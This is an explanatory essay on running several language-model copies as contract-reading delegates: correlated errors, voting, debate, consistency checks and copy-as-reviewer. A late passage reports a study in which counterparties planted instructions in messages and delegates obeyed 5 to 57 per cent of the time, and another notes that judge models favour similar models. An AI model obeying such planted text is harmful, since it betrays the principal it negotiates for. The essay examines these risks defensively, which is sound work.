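Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether different versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each went through a million tests. Each version was very reliable on its own, but several failed on the same test much more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, though only for the problem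 they had set. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the joint failures to programmers interpreting ambiguous specifications the same way, using the same design strategies and reasoning along similar lines.

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that versions of a program written by programmers who never communicate still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. A delegate's copies likewise tend to misread the same contracts. If θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, two versions both fail with probability E[θ²]. This is larger than the (E[θ])² expected under independence, unless every input is equally difficult.

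In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that come from deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If method A fails on input x with probability θ_A(x) and method B with probability θ_B(x), one version of each both fail with probability

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The second method adds little if both fail on the same inputs. In either case, an A–B pair fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair, because 2θ_Aθ_B never exceeds θ_A² + θ_B².

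Suppose the cleaning firm adds a second delegate that is as accurate as the first and finds the same ten contracts hard, but the five contracts that mislead it are different. The two delegates both err on 1.1 offers in 100, compared with 5.0 for two copies of the first delegate. If the firm adds a third delegate, misled by another five contracts, a vote of the three makes 2.8 errors per 100 offers, compared with 7.1 for three copies of one delegate. But if the same five contracts mislead all three delegates, the vote still makes 7.1 errors, so the benefit of mixing models depends on whether they misread the same contracts.

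### How alike different models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which weakens the case for combining the two best models a firm can buy.

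However, this measure is how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it is not ρ. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always agree, so the measure would be 100 per cent for any pair.

Another of Kim and colleagues' tests is closer to reading a contract. Twenty models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Errors in the human ratings may explain part of this correlation, because a human rating that is too high makes every model's rating look too low.

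Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that models can agree even when a question has no right answer. They showed models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), reached 0.35 for some pairs of models. If both models chose the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean they agreed on 51 per cent of the strings, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Shared facts can't explain this, and the researchers attribute it to similar built-in tendencies. But since no choice was wrong, the result doesn't measure error correlation and gives little indication of how two models would read a renewal clause.

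Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' tests with real questions matter more to the firm. They pooled 125 votes from five models on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. No way of combining the votes was consistently more accurate than a single answer. However, the expert questions were an extreme case. Accuracy on them was 5.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and voting cannot help when most models prefer the wrong answer.

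### Why some mixed teams beat their best member

Other studies of mixed models seem to contradict each other, partly because they compare the vote with different baselines. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the study by Chen, Xun and colleagues, each member's score is itself the result of a vote over 16 samples.

| Study and team | Average member | Best member | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
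| Fortuna and Bertalanič, five models of very different strength | 61.0 | 86.8 | 83.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 31.9 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Chen, Xun and colleagues, two similar models, one mathematics benchmark | 74.0 | 75.3 | 79.7 |
| Tunctürk and colleagues, three models reading chemical records | 86.2 | 100 | 98.9 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič chose their first team on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Its members' errors had a correlation of 0.37, much lower than the average of 0.78 between copies of one model. Yet the team scored 3.4 to 4.3 points below its best member in all ten random splits of the questions.

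The gap in skill can explain this even without correlated errors. If one model is right 87 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, four others are each right 60 per cent of the time, and all five are independent, an equal vote is right 78 per cent of the time. The best rule for independent voters weights each vote by ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. The strong model's weight is 1.90 and the weak models' weights total 1.62, so the strong model should decide alone.

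Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, avoided this problem by using two models of similar accuracy, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their method, ModelSwitch, samples the first model several times and stops if all its answers match. Otherwise it samples the second model and takes a weighted vote that gives more weight to models that are more consistent and generally stronger. It beat the better model's self-consistency on all six benchmarks and used 34 per cent fewer samples than the budget allowed. It beat the better model even on a benchmark where the two models' scores were more than 10 points apart. Both models date from 2024, so the size of the gain may not be the same with newer ones.

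*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on a task that required extracting official hazard statements from the web pages of nine chemical substances. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B each read every page ten times, and a program kept each statement that a majority reported. The vote masked 36 of 37 failures by single models. Thirty of those failures were Qwen's, and GPT-5-mini had none. The vote protected the system against its weakest model, but a firm could have avoided every failure by using GPT-5-mini alone.

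The study also provides little evidence about whether the models' failures are correlated. All of Gemini's failures were on one substance, and all of Qwen's were on three others. These four were among the seven substances with more than one hazard statement. If each model's failures had fallen on random substances within that group, there would have been a 4/7 chance of no overlap. The vote failed once, when a call to Gemini was lost and Qwen omitted a statement. The program then kept a statement only if both remaining models reported it, so Qwen's omission removed it.

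Mixing models helped more with estimates. On Fermi problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič's team of five small models had an average error of 1.45 powers of ten, compared with 1.80 for its best member. If one model's estimate is too high and another's is too low, their average may be closer to the truth than either, whereas yes-or-no votes have no middle value. The models' biases still had a correlation of 0.63, or 0.41 without the problems whose official answers looked implausible. A firm that wants an estimate of a contract's yearly cost may therefore gain more from adding a second model than a firm that wants a yes-or-no answer.

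ModelSwitch stops as soon as the first model's samples agree, so if a contract misleads every copy of the first model, the second model never reads it. For signing decisions, the firm should use the second model differently, for example by calling it whenever all five copies agree and letting the delegate act only if the second model agrees too. In the example with 100 offers, this cuts wrong decisions from 3.0 to 0.07 and sends about nine more offers to the manager if different contracts mislead the two models. If the same contracts mislead both, wrong decisions fall only to 2.7.

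### Letting the copies confer

In multi-agent debate, each copy first answers alone, then sees the other copies' answers and may revise its own. After one or more rounds of revision, a program counts the final answers. Choi and colleagues compared debate with a plain vote on the first answers, using five copies and seven sets of questions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

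| Model | One copy | Vote without debate | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

Qwen's drop after two rounds of debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 per cent without debate and 76 per cent with it. On the other six sets, debate did about as well as the plain vote. Llama lost accuracy on most sets. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debate and voting were nearly equal on the two sets that Choi and colleagues tested.

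They explain this with a model in which each copy's belief works like an urn of balls. Suppose a copy has s balls, of which a stand for the right answer, so it gives the right answer with probability p = a/s. In each round it sees n answers and adds one ball for each. If those answers are right with average probability p, the copy adds np balls for the right answer on average, and its expected new belief is

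(a + np) / (s + n) = (ps + np) / (s + n) = p.

Debate therefore doesn't change a copy's expected belief in the right answer, as long as the copies whose answers it sees have the same average belief as it does. Identical copies that all see one another's answers meet this condition. In the experiments, the five copies' average accuracy did stay almost flat from round to round.

The theorem does not cover everything that conferring can do. Its urn model includes the copies' answers but not their arguments. A copy that finds the break option in an annex and quotes it gives the others evidence as well as another vote. Anchan and Sen also point out that the vote's accuracy can change even when the expected belief stays constant. Suppose five independent copies are each right 60 per cent of the time, so a majority of them is right 68 per cent of the time. If they confer and all adopt the answer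 of one randomly chosen copy, each copy is still right 60 per cent of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls to 60 per cent. Something like this probably happened in the arithmetic test.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate favour correct answers. When copies kept any answer that matched the previous majority, Qwen scored 76.3 per cent after two rounds, still slightly below the plain vote. When the researchers used the answer key to lock in every correct answer, it scored about 83 per cent after five rounds. Conferring would therefore be valuable if the copies could recognise a correct answer.

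Hu (2026) explains in *One Axis, No Brake* why this is hard. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a program that blocks only harmful revisions has to know which original answers were right. Across six model families, the best available signals of correctness, such as the model's stated confidence or its internal state, had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89. Changing the model's internal state to make it trust its own answers more reduced both harmful and helpful revisions.

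Hu's experiments also show that a majority can strongly influence a model's answer. Models answered a multiple-choice question, saw how many peers had supposedly chosen a different answer, and answered again. They abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when the peers were unanimous as when they were divided. In groups of agents that revised repeatedly, the initial answers largely determined the result. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups that started mostly wrong reached the right consensus at most 32 per cent of the time, and groups that started mostly right did so at least 71 per cent of the time. Going from 6 to 24 agents made no difference, and groups of mixed models scored below their best member. In Hu's first experiment, the models saw only their peers' choices and sometimes their confidence, so it measures social pressure without arguments.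 Copies might do better if they quote the contract to each other.

Fortuna and Bertalanič, by contrast, found large gains from revision. On GSM8K, accuracy for teams of five rose from 34.1 to 61.9 per cent after two rounds of revision. But a copy with one peer gained 26.5 points and a copy with 29 peers gained 26.6, which suggests that the number of peers hardly mattered. These models had to answer before explaining, so revision gave them their first chance to work through the problem. A single agent with five times the token budget gained 12.4 points. The experiment did not test a copy revising its answer alone, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 14 points came from seeing one other answer. Two models reasoned before answering anyway, and they gained only 3.2 and 6.7 points across all tasks.

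Larger groups sometimes did worse. After revision, teams of 30 scored one point lower on GSM8K than teams of five. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that when several peers share a wrong intermediate result, the others can be drawn towards it. Revision also did not improve Fermi estimates, where a copy has no step it can easily check.

If the firm lets its copies confer, it should record their independent votes first. A 3–2 vote can become 5–0 after a discussion that adds no new information about the contract. The error rates that the firm measured for each kind of vote apply only to copies that haven't seen each other's answers, so it needs to calibrate a separate threshold for votes taken after a discussion.

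### One copy with the whole budget

The firm could also run a single copy and let it reason for as long as five would have in total. Anchan and Sen compare N copies that each have a thinking budget of b tokens with one copy that has a budget of N × b. They assume that longer thinking lowers the error rate towards a limit, ε_∞, the share of cases that the copy still gets wrong however long it thinks. A vote of many copies has its own limit, the floor F from shared errors. In the long run,

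- parallel copies win if F < ε_∞,
- and the single copy wins if F > ε_∞.

If the two are equal, the result depends on the size of the budget. Anchan and Sen illustrate the rule with an error rate of 0.08 + 0.22e^(−b), which is 16.1 per cent for a budget of one unit and approaches 8 per cent as the budget grows. Under a common shock, the error rate of parallel copies can't fall below ρ times 16.1 per cent, so parallel copies are more accurate at large budgets if ρ is below 0.08/0.161, or 0.497. The table gives the error rates calculated from their formulas.

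| Total budget | One copy that thinks longer | Vote of short runs, ρ = 0.2 | Vote of short runs, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 16.1% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| 3 units | 9.1% | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| 5 units | 8.1% | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| Unlimited | 8.00% | 3.2% | 8.05% |

When ρ is 0.5, the two limits are almost the same, but the single copy is clearly better at the budgets a firm would use. The long-run condition is therefore not enough to choose between three copies and one.

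The threshold of 0.497 holds only for this invented curve and a common shock, so the firm can't apply it to its own delegate. But it can sometimes use the upper limit on F that follows from one copy's error rate and ρ. If that limit is below ε_∞, enough parallel copies will beat longer thinking whatever the pattern of errors. In Anchan and Sen's example with a floor of at most 3.1 per cent, many parallel copies do better if a single copy can't get its error rate below 3.1 per cent, however long it thinks.

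Longer thinking can also reduce the errors that remain however many copies vote, because each copy may then misunderstand fewer cases. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3 gave mostly wrong answers on far fewer problems when it reasoned first. The firm should therefore give one copy enough time to reason before spending money on a second and third. Once further thinking stops changing the answers, extra copies can still remove errors that vary from run to run.

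For the cost of running five copies, a single copy can also do more than five times as much thinking as one normal run, because it reads the contract only once. Suppose the contract and instructions take up 20,000 tokens and a normal run adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Five copies process 110,000 tokens in total, so one copy with the same total could use 90,000 for reasoning, 45 times the normal amount. If output tokens, including reasoning, cost five times as much as input tokens, the same money buys 13 times the normal amount. Discounts for repeated input would reduce this further. The single copy also takes longer to finish than five copies running at the same time, which matters if the supplier's offer expires in ten minutes.

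A copy with a very long context can find the right answer but fail to report it in the required format. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5 and 6 per cent at every length. But with the longest text, 25.5 per cent of the responses omitted the answer line required by the instructions at the top, and most of those responses still contained the right number. A coordinator that looks for a final "yes" or "no" would find no vote in such a response. Repeating the format instruction next to the question should help, though Anchan and Sen did not test this.

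The firm can compare all these alternatives on the 200 old contracts it has already tested. The majority answer was wrong on about ten of them, and rerunning those ten is the most direct way to see whether a reworded prompt, a second model, a discussion or a longer run corrects the error. The firm should also rerun a sample of the other 190, because a change that corrects some of the ten could introduce more errors elsewhere. Ten contracts allow only a rough comparison. If an alternative corrects three of them, its true success rate on such contracts could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

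## Checking each other's reading of contract terms

A vote on an offer counts only the copies' answers, not how they interpreted its terms. If the copies instead report what they think each term means, a program can compare their interpretations and show the firm which sentence needs attention.

### A form for the renewal clause

Suppose the supplier's renewal clause reads:

> 14. This Agreement runs for twelve months from the Start Date and renews for further terms of twelve months. The Customer may end it on 30 days' written notice within the first 90 days of a term.

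The firm's mandate asks for a right to leave within 90 days, which is also ambiguous. It could mean that the firm can be out of the contract 90 days after deciding to leave, or that it can decide to leave at any time in the first 90 days. If the firm wants the second, the operator can make this precise by asking what happens if the firm gives notice near the end of that period, say on day 80.

Five copies then fill in the same form without seeing each other's answers. The price of €48,000 a year comes to about €131.51 a day.

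| Copy | Notice period | Contract ends | Payable after day 80 | Words relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 days | day 110 | €3,945 | "30 days' written notice within the first 90 days" |
| B | 30 days | day 110 | €3,945 | "30 days' written notice within the first 90 days" |
| C | 30 days | day 365 | €37,479 | "end it on 30 days' written notice within the first 90 days" |
| D | 30 days | day 110 | €3,945 | "30 days' written notice within the first 90 days" |
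| E | 90 days | day 170 | €11,836 | "within the first 90 days of a term" |

A program compares the columns and reports two different notice periods and three different end dates. It also searches the contract for each quotation, to catch any copy that relied on words the contract doesn't contain.

A yes-or-no vote would have hidden most of this. Suppose the copies had voted on whether the firm can give notice on day 80 and leave before the end of the year. Copies A, B, D and E would have voted yes, enough to sign under a four-out-of-five rule. But E would have voted yes only because it misread the notice period. And if C is right, leaving would cost the firm €37,479 instead of €3,945.

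Each difference between the copies' readings should be traceable to particular words in the contract. Copy E treated the 90 days as the notice period, which the words "30 days' written notice" rule out. The other copies disagree about what "within the first 90 days" applies to. If it applies to the notice, the firm can give notice on day 80 and leave on day 110. If it applies to ending the agreement, the firm must give notice by day 60 to leave by day 90. Notice given on day 80 would then be too late, and the firm would have to pay until the end of the year.

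When two copies fill in the form differently, another copy can look for the wording that caused the difference. It receives the contract and both forms, and names the shortest passage that would settle the matter if it were clearer. It may pick the wrong passage, so the operator should test the answer by rewriting the passage and having fresh copies fill in the form. Every form should show day 110 if the clause becomes "The Customer may give notice on any of the first 90 days of a term, and this Agreement ends 30 days later", and day 365 if it becomes "The Customer may end this Agreement on 30 days' notice, provided that it ends by day 90 of a term".

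Testing both versions is useful because models don't always follow a change in wording. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid one clause in each of three real contracts and asked six models which of four options the parties had agreed to. Accuracy fell from 88 to 60 per cent when they redrafted the contracts to favour the other side, and they describe the models as "excessively obstinate". That task was harder than reading a visible clause, but if every copy still reports day 110 after the second rewrite, the copies are probably relying on the usual terms of such contracts rather than the terms of this one.

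### Answers that have to fit together

Comparing forms exposes a mistake only if the copies differ. Other checks look for contradictions among a single copy's answers, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the firm can leave the contract after giving notice on day 80, the contract can't bind it for the full twelve months. If notice on day 80 is in time, so is notice on day 70. When notice is valid, the end date must equal the notice date plus the notice period, and the amount payable must equal the remaining days times the daily price.

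*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed checks of this kind for questions whose right answers are hard to obtain. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applied them to forecasts. For example, if a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance of happening and a 60 per cent chance of not happening, at least one figure is wrong, and a gambler could profit by betting against both.

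The operator can ask whether the firm may leave the cleaning contract early if it gives notice on day 80, and whether it would still be bound until the end of the year if it gave notice that day. Exactly one answer should be yes. The operator should ask the two questions in separate runs, because a copy that sees its first answer can make the second consistent with it.

The share of contradictory pairs gives a minimum error rate. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, and a consistent pair contains either none or two. If i is the share of cases with contradictory answers and c the share on which both answers are wrong, then

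error rate = i/2 + c.

The firm can observe i but not c. Arbel and Hoffman's data suggest how large c can be. They described disputes over 145 recently filed agreements and asked models, in separate sessions, whether one party should win and whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85 per cent of the time, so if exactly one party could win each dispute, at least 7.5 per cent of the answers were wrong. In an earlier set of 60 agreements, 18 per cent of the answers were wrong. If that rate also held for the 145, contradictions revealed fewer than half of the errors, and the rest were in pairs whose answers were consistent but both wrong.

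Copy E, for example, made one mistake and reasoned correctly from it, so its form passes the arithmetic checks. Day 80 plus 90 days is day 170, and 90 days at €131.51 a day cost €11,836.

### How stable models' legal readings are

Rewording a question can reveal a fault that repeating it might not. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 insurance disputes, wording each question in nine ways. Some wordings reversed "yes or no" or the order of two lettered options, some negated the question, and others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. Out of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. GPT-4 did best, but it was fully consistent on five disputes and gave the same judgment under at least eight wordings on 68.

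Under the simplest wording, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters judged that the policy covered the loss in all 138 disputes, so a firm running five copies would probably have seen a unanimous vote every time. Across all nine wordings, however, the model split five to four on 129 of the disputes. A model that always answers "yes" or "A" would also split five to four, because those answers favour cover under five of the wordings and oppose it under the other four. This suggests that the Llama model was mostly ignoring the question.

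These results probably overstate the problem for a modern delegate. None of the models is recent, and they had to give their judgment in the first token, without reasoning. Some of the wordings were also awkward. Purushothama and colleagues concede that even people find it hard to say whether they disagree with a statement that somebody is not covered. Four of the nine wordings accounted for two thirds of the minority judgments, although the answers to the other five still matched only a third of the time. A firm should use rewordings that a careful person would find easy, so that it doesn't mistake the model's trouble with grammar for trouble with the contract.

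In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, changing the names and setting out the facts and the best arguments for each side. They asked each of three models 20 times which party should win, using the same wording each time and a temperature of zero. They counted a model as unstable on a question if any of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

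| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude was four times as stable as GPT-4o but no more accurate. The questions were deliberately hard ones on which judges had disagreed. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis; the models had weighed the same arguments differently from run to run. All three models date from 2024. A contract for office cleaning should also raise fewer questions on which judges would disagree.

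Instability also seems concentrated in particular questions. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi reworded each of five contested disputes 2,000 times and concluded that models are unreliable judges. Arbel and Hoffman estimated from his reported results for GPT-4.1 that its verdict changed in at most 3 per cent of the rewordings in two disputes, 2 to 9 per cent in a third, and between 28 and 52 per cent in the other two. They were answering a critic, and they had to infer these figures because Choi reported how widely the model's judgments varied, not how often its verdict changed. Still, if only a few clauses are unstable, the firm can use rewording to find the ones a person should read.

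### Should a model's reading count as evidence?

Arbel and Hoffman think courts should accept a model's reading as evidence when a contract leaves something out. They argue that a contract's clauses depend on one another. For example, the price reflects who bears which risk, which in turn affects the terms for leaving. A reader can therefore infer a missing term from the others, and models do this better than people. On the three contracts with a hidden clause, the models were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for lawyers and 55 per cent for members of the public. On 119 other commercial contracts, mostly filed in 2026, the six models averaged 87 per cent.

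They don't want models to replace judges. Each side would disclose its model, version and prompt, the other side could run its own query, and the judge would weigh the results. They also suggest that parties could name a model in the contract and run it before signing to see how it would fill any gaps.

Critics object that nobody can check such readings. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, whom Arbel and Hoffman quote, write that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party could keep rewording the question until the model gave the answer it wanted. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that when the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", he implicitly assumed that the word had one correct meaning and that a capable model could supply it. It notes that much of the criticism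 addresses only the second assumption, not the more basic first one.

Hiding a clause provides a right answer to check against, but only for terms the parties wrote down. Real disputes often concern events nobody foresaw, or points the parties avoided because they couldn't agree. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge this and aren't sure whether unwritten terms would be harder to predict.

The results also show that a firm should distrust its copies when a clause is unusual. The models were right 93.6 per cent of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market rule, but only 59.8 per cent of the time when it reversed the rule. A model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so the exact figures are uncertain. But all six models got the same five contracts wrong, and all five had unusual terms, such as a licence that let its holder sublicense to anyone without asking. An unusual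 renewal clause from a supplier is therefore the kind most likely to hurt the cleaning firm, and also the kind its copies are most likely to misread together.

If a clause can be read in two ways, the firm can ask before signing for wording that allows only one. This gives it an advantage over a judge, who must choose between the two readings after the parties have signed.

### Telling ambiguity from error

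Copies may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because the contract is ambiguous. A reading is a mistake if the contract's wording rules it out. "30 days' written notice" rules out copy E's 90 days, so the program can discard copy E's form. Nothing in clause 14 rules out either copy C's reading or the one shared by copies A, B and D, so the clause is ambiguous. Running more copies would show which reading the model gives more often, but not which one the supplier or a court would adopt.

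Agreement doesn't prove that a text is clear, either. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination, using the same marking rules and reference answers. On ten of the 15, where the rules were clear, everyone gave similar marks. The rules didn't cover answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of ten, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the higher range, three gave marks between the two ranges, and one gave marks near the lower range but not consistently within it.

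Anyone looking only at the models would have thought the rules were fairly clear. The study is small, with one dissenting examiner and a handful of disputed answers, and marking essays differs from reading contracts. But the pattern held across every model size and company tested, so copies of a single model may well agree on one reading of a clause that qualified people read in two ways.

The firm should therefore look for a second reading even when its copies agree. The operator can tell one copy to make the best case for the opposite result, quoting the contract, and tell another to find words that rule that result out. This might have produced copy C's reading even without copy C. But a model told to find a second meaning will probably find one in almost any sentence, so the firm should try the same instructions on clauses that it and its suppliers have applied for years without a dispute,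 to see how often they raise a false alarm.

When both readings remain plausible, the firm should ask the supplier to redraft the clause. The first rewrite of clause 14 is short, and it removes a difference of €33,534 in what the firm would owe after giving notice on day 80. Asking carries some risk. Arbel and Hoffman describe parties who stay silent about an unfavourable reading because raising it could expose a disagreement that costs more than the deal is worth. The supplier might insist on the stricter version, but the firm would learn this before it signed. If the supplier won't change the clause, the firm should judge the offer on the worse reading. Under copy C's reading, the clause doesn't give the firm the right it wants, so the delegate should refuse the offer or escalate it.

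### What every copy can miss

These checks all fail if every copy is missing the same information. Suppose the supplier never sent its general terms, which cancel the exit right in clause 14. Five copies could quote clause 14 accurately, agree on day 110 and pass every consistency check, and still be wrong that the exit right applies.

Copies can agree about a contract they haven't seen. In another of Arbel and Hoffman's tests, the models received only the contract's title and a message that the text was missing, and had to infer the answer. They were right 68 per cent of the time. On a lawyer's fee agreement, they did as well without the contract as with it. If a page with the exit right is missing from the firm's scan, the copies may supply a typical exit right from what they learned in training. Requiring a quotation from the contract guards against this. A program can also list every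 annex, clause and outside document that the contract mentions and check that each is in the file. It can't detect a missing document that the contract never mentions, so the firm should ask the supplier to confirm that the file is complete.

The same trouble can arise when a definition is in the file but every copy overlooks it. Clause 14 counts from the "Start Date". Suppose clause 1 defines this as the day the supplier signs, three weeks before the first clean, but all five copies count from the first clean. Their day 80 is then day 101 of the term, which is too late on either reading, and the firm would owe €34,718 for the rest of the year. To reduce this risk, the operator can add a definitions field to the form and have a program check that each copy quotes the definition of every capitalised term it relies on.

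Arbel and Hoffman found an almost unanimous error of this sort in a contract for bottles. The models had to say what price the manufacturer could charge for unsold stock. The hidden clause let the manufacturer choose between the current market price and the cost of materials plus storage. In 84 runs, the models had correctly answered an earlier question about the same clause. None of those runs produced the right price, and 81 produced the same wrong answer, the contract price listed in section 1. The researchers think this conspicuous figure drew the models away from the right answer.

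A counterparty can also deliberately write text that misleads the delegate. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models as negotiators for a principal. In some episodes, the counterparty's message contained an instruction to the delegate, such as to accept the offer. Delegates obeyed in 5 to 57 per cent of those episodes, depending on the model. The tests measured unauthorised acceptances and disclosures, not misread clauses, and the models ran with little or no reasoning.

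Voting may not help, because every copy reads the same message. The worst model obeys such messages 57 per cent of the time. If every message has that same chance of working on each copy, and the copies err independently, a majority of five would obey 63 per cent of the time. If instead some messages always work on this model and the rest never do, the majority would obey 57 per cent of the time. For the best model, which obeys 5 per cent of the time, a vote would cut the rate to 0.1 per cent in the first case and leave it at 5 per cent in the second.

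The firm can limit the damage by controlling what each copy reads. Copies that fill in the form need the contract but not the supplier's emails, and the operator can compare their answers with answers from copies that have read both. If only the copies that read the emails report a free exit on day 80, the emails either contain a real promise, which belongs in the contract, or have misled the copies. This comparison doesn't help when the misleading text is in the contract.

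### One copy as a reviewer

The copies so far have read the contract separately. In a review, a second copy receives the first copy's completed form along with the contract and looks for mistakes. Anchan and Sen model how often this succeeds as

effective detection = detection rate × (1 − dependence).

The detection rate is how often the reviewer finds an error whose cause it doesn't share. Dependence is the probability that the reviewer shares the cause, in which case it is assumed to find nothing. A reviewer with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a dependence of 0.6 catches 32 per cent of errors.

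Copies may also be too lenient with each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and no reviewer resembles a copy more closely than another copy does. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also list a preference for a model's own output among the known biases of such judges. These findings concern scores for whole answers. A reviewer has less room for leniency when it has to find a sentence in the contract that contradicts a stated notice period, so the operator should ask for that sentence instead of a score.

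Anchan and Sen suggest that a reviewer with a fresh context may depend less on the first answer than a copy that checks its own work. They cite earlier research in which a model that reconsidered the same evidence in the same context tended to repeat its error. A fresh copy sees the same facts about the contract, but may process them differently without the first copy's long chain of reasoning. Anchan and Sen call this hypothesis plausible but not established. To test it, they propose giving the same review instructions to a fresh copy and to the copy that produced the answer. They expect the fresh copy's advantage to grow as the context gets longer.

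The firm could run this test on its 200 old contracts, of which one copy would misread about 18. It could also estimate dependence by planting errors. If somebody changes the notice period on a correct form from 30 days to 60, the reviewer has no reason to share the mistake, so the share of planted errors it finds estimates the detection rate. The share of the delegate's own errors it finds estimates effective detection, and

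dependence = 1 − (share of own errors found) / (share of planted errors found).

A reviewer that finds 80 per cent of the planted errors and 32 per cent of the delegate's own would have a dependence of 0.6. This estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot for reasons unrelated to dependence, and it will be rough in any case because there are only 18 real errors.

How the firm handles flagged contracts matters as much as how many errors the reviewer finds. In the example with 100 offers, one copy makes 9.2 errors, and this reviewer would catch 2.9 of them. If the manager then decided those offers correctly, the total would fall to 6.3. If a fresh copy decided them instead, the total would fall only to 7.8, because a second copy errs on 54 per cent of the offers that the first one got wrong.

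The reviewer will also flag some correct readings. If it does so 10 per cent of the time, the manager receives about 12 contracts, of which one in four was misread. At €100 a contract, reading them costs €1,200. Preventing 2.9 wrong decisions at an average cost of €2,000 saves about €5,900, so the review is still worthwhile.

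## Which bargaining decisions a vote can improve

Copies that vote on how many days' notice clause 14 requires can correct each other's mistakes, because the question has a right answer. Voting is less suited to other decisions in a negotiation, such as what the firm's old desks are worth, which of two good offers its manager would prefer, or whether to turn down a first offer in the hope of a better one.

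| Decision | Example | Effect of a vote | Better use of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with a right answer | Does the offer meet the mandate? What does it cost in total? | Removes errors that vary between copies | Vote, and let a program do the arithmetic |
| Estimate | What would the desks sell for? | Averaging removes scatter but keeps shared bias | Average, then compare with real prices |
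| Principal's preference | Should the cleaners come before or after work? | Returns the model's usual choice | Check whether the mandate answers it, and if not, ask |
| Strategic move | Should the firm refuse a low first offer? | Can change how often the delegate makes each move | Vote on the analysis and choose the move once |

One question can involve all four. If the firm asks its copies whether to accept the supplier's offer, they have to judge whether it meets the mandate, how the price compares with the market, what the manager would prefer and whether the supplier would go lower. A 3–2 vote could reflect disagreement about any of these, so the operator should ask about each one separately.

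### Contracts that lose money

Whether a contract will make a loss is usually a matter of calculation, but some delegates get it wrong often. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models bargain over a supply contract in 9,840 negotiations. The seller makes each unit for $30 and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and each offer names a quantity q and a total payment T. With D for demand,

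seller's profit = T − 30q, and buyer's expected profit = 60 · E[min(D, q)] − T.

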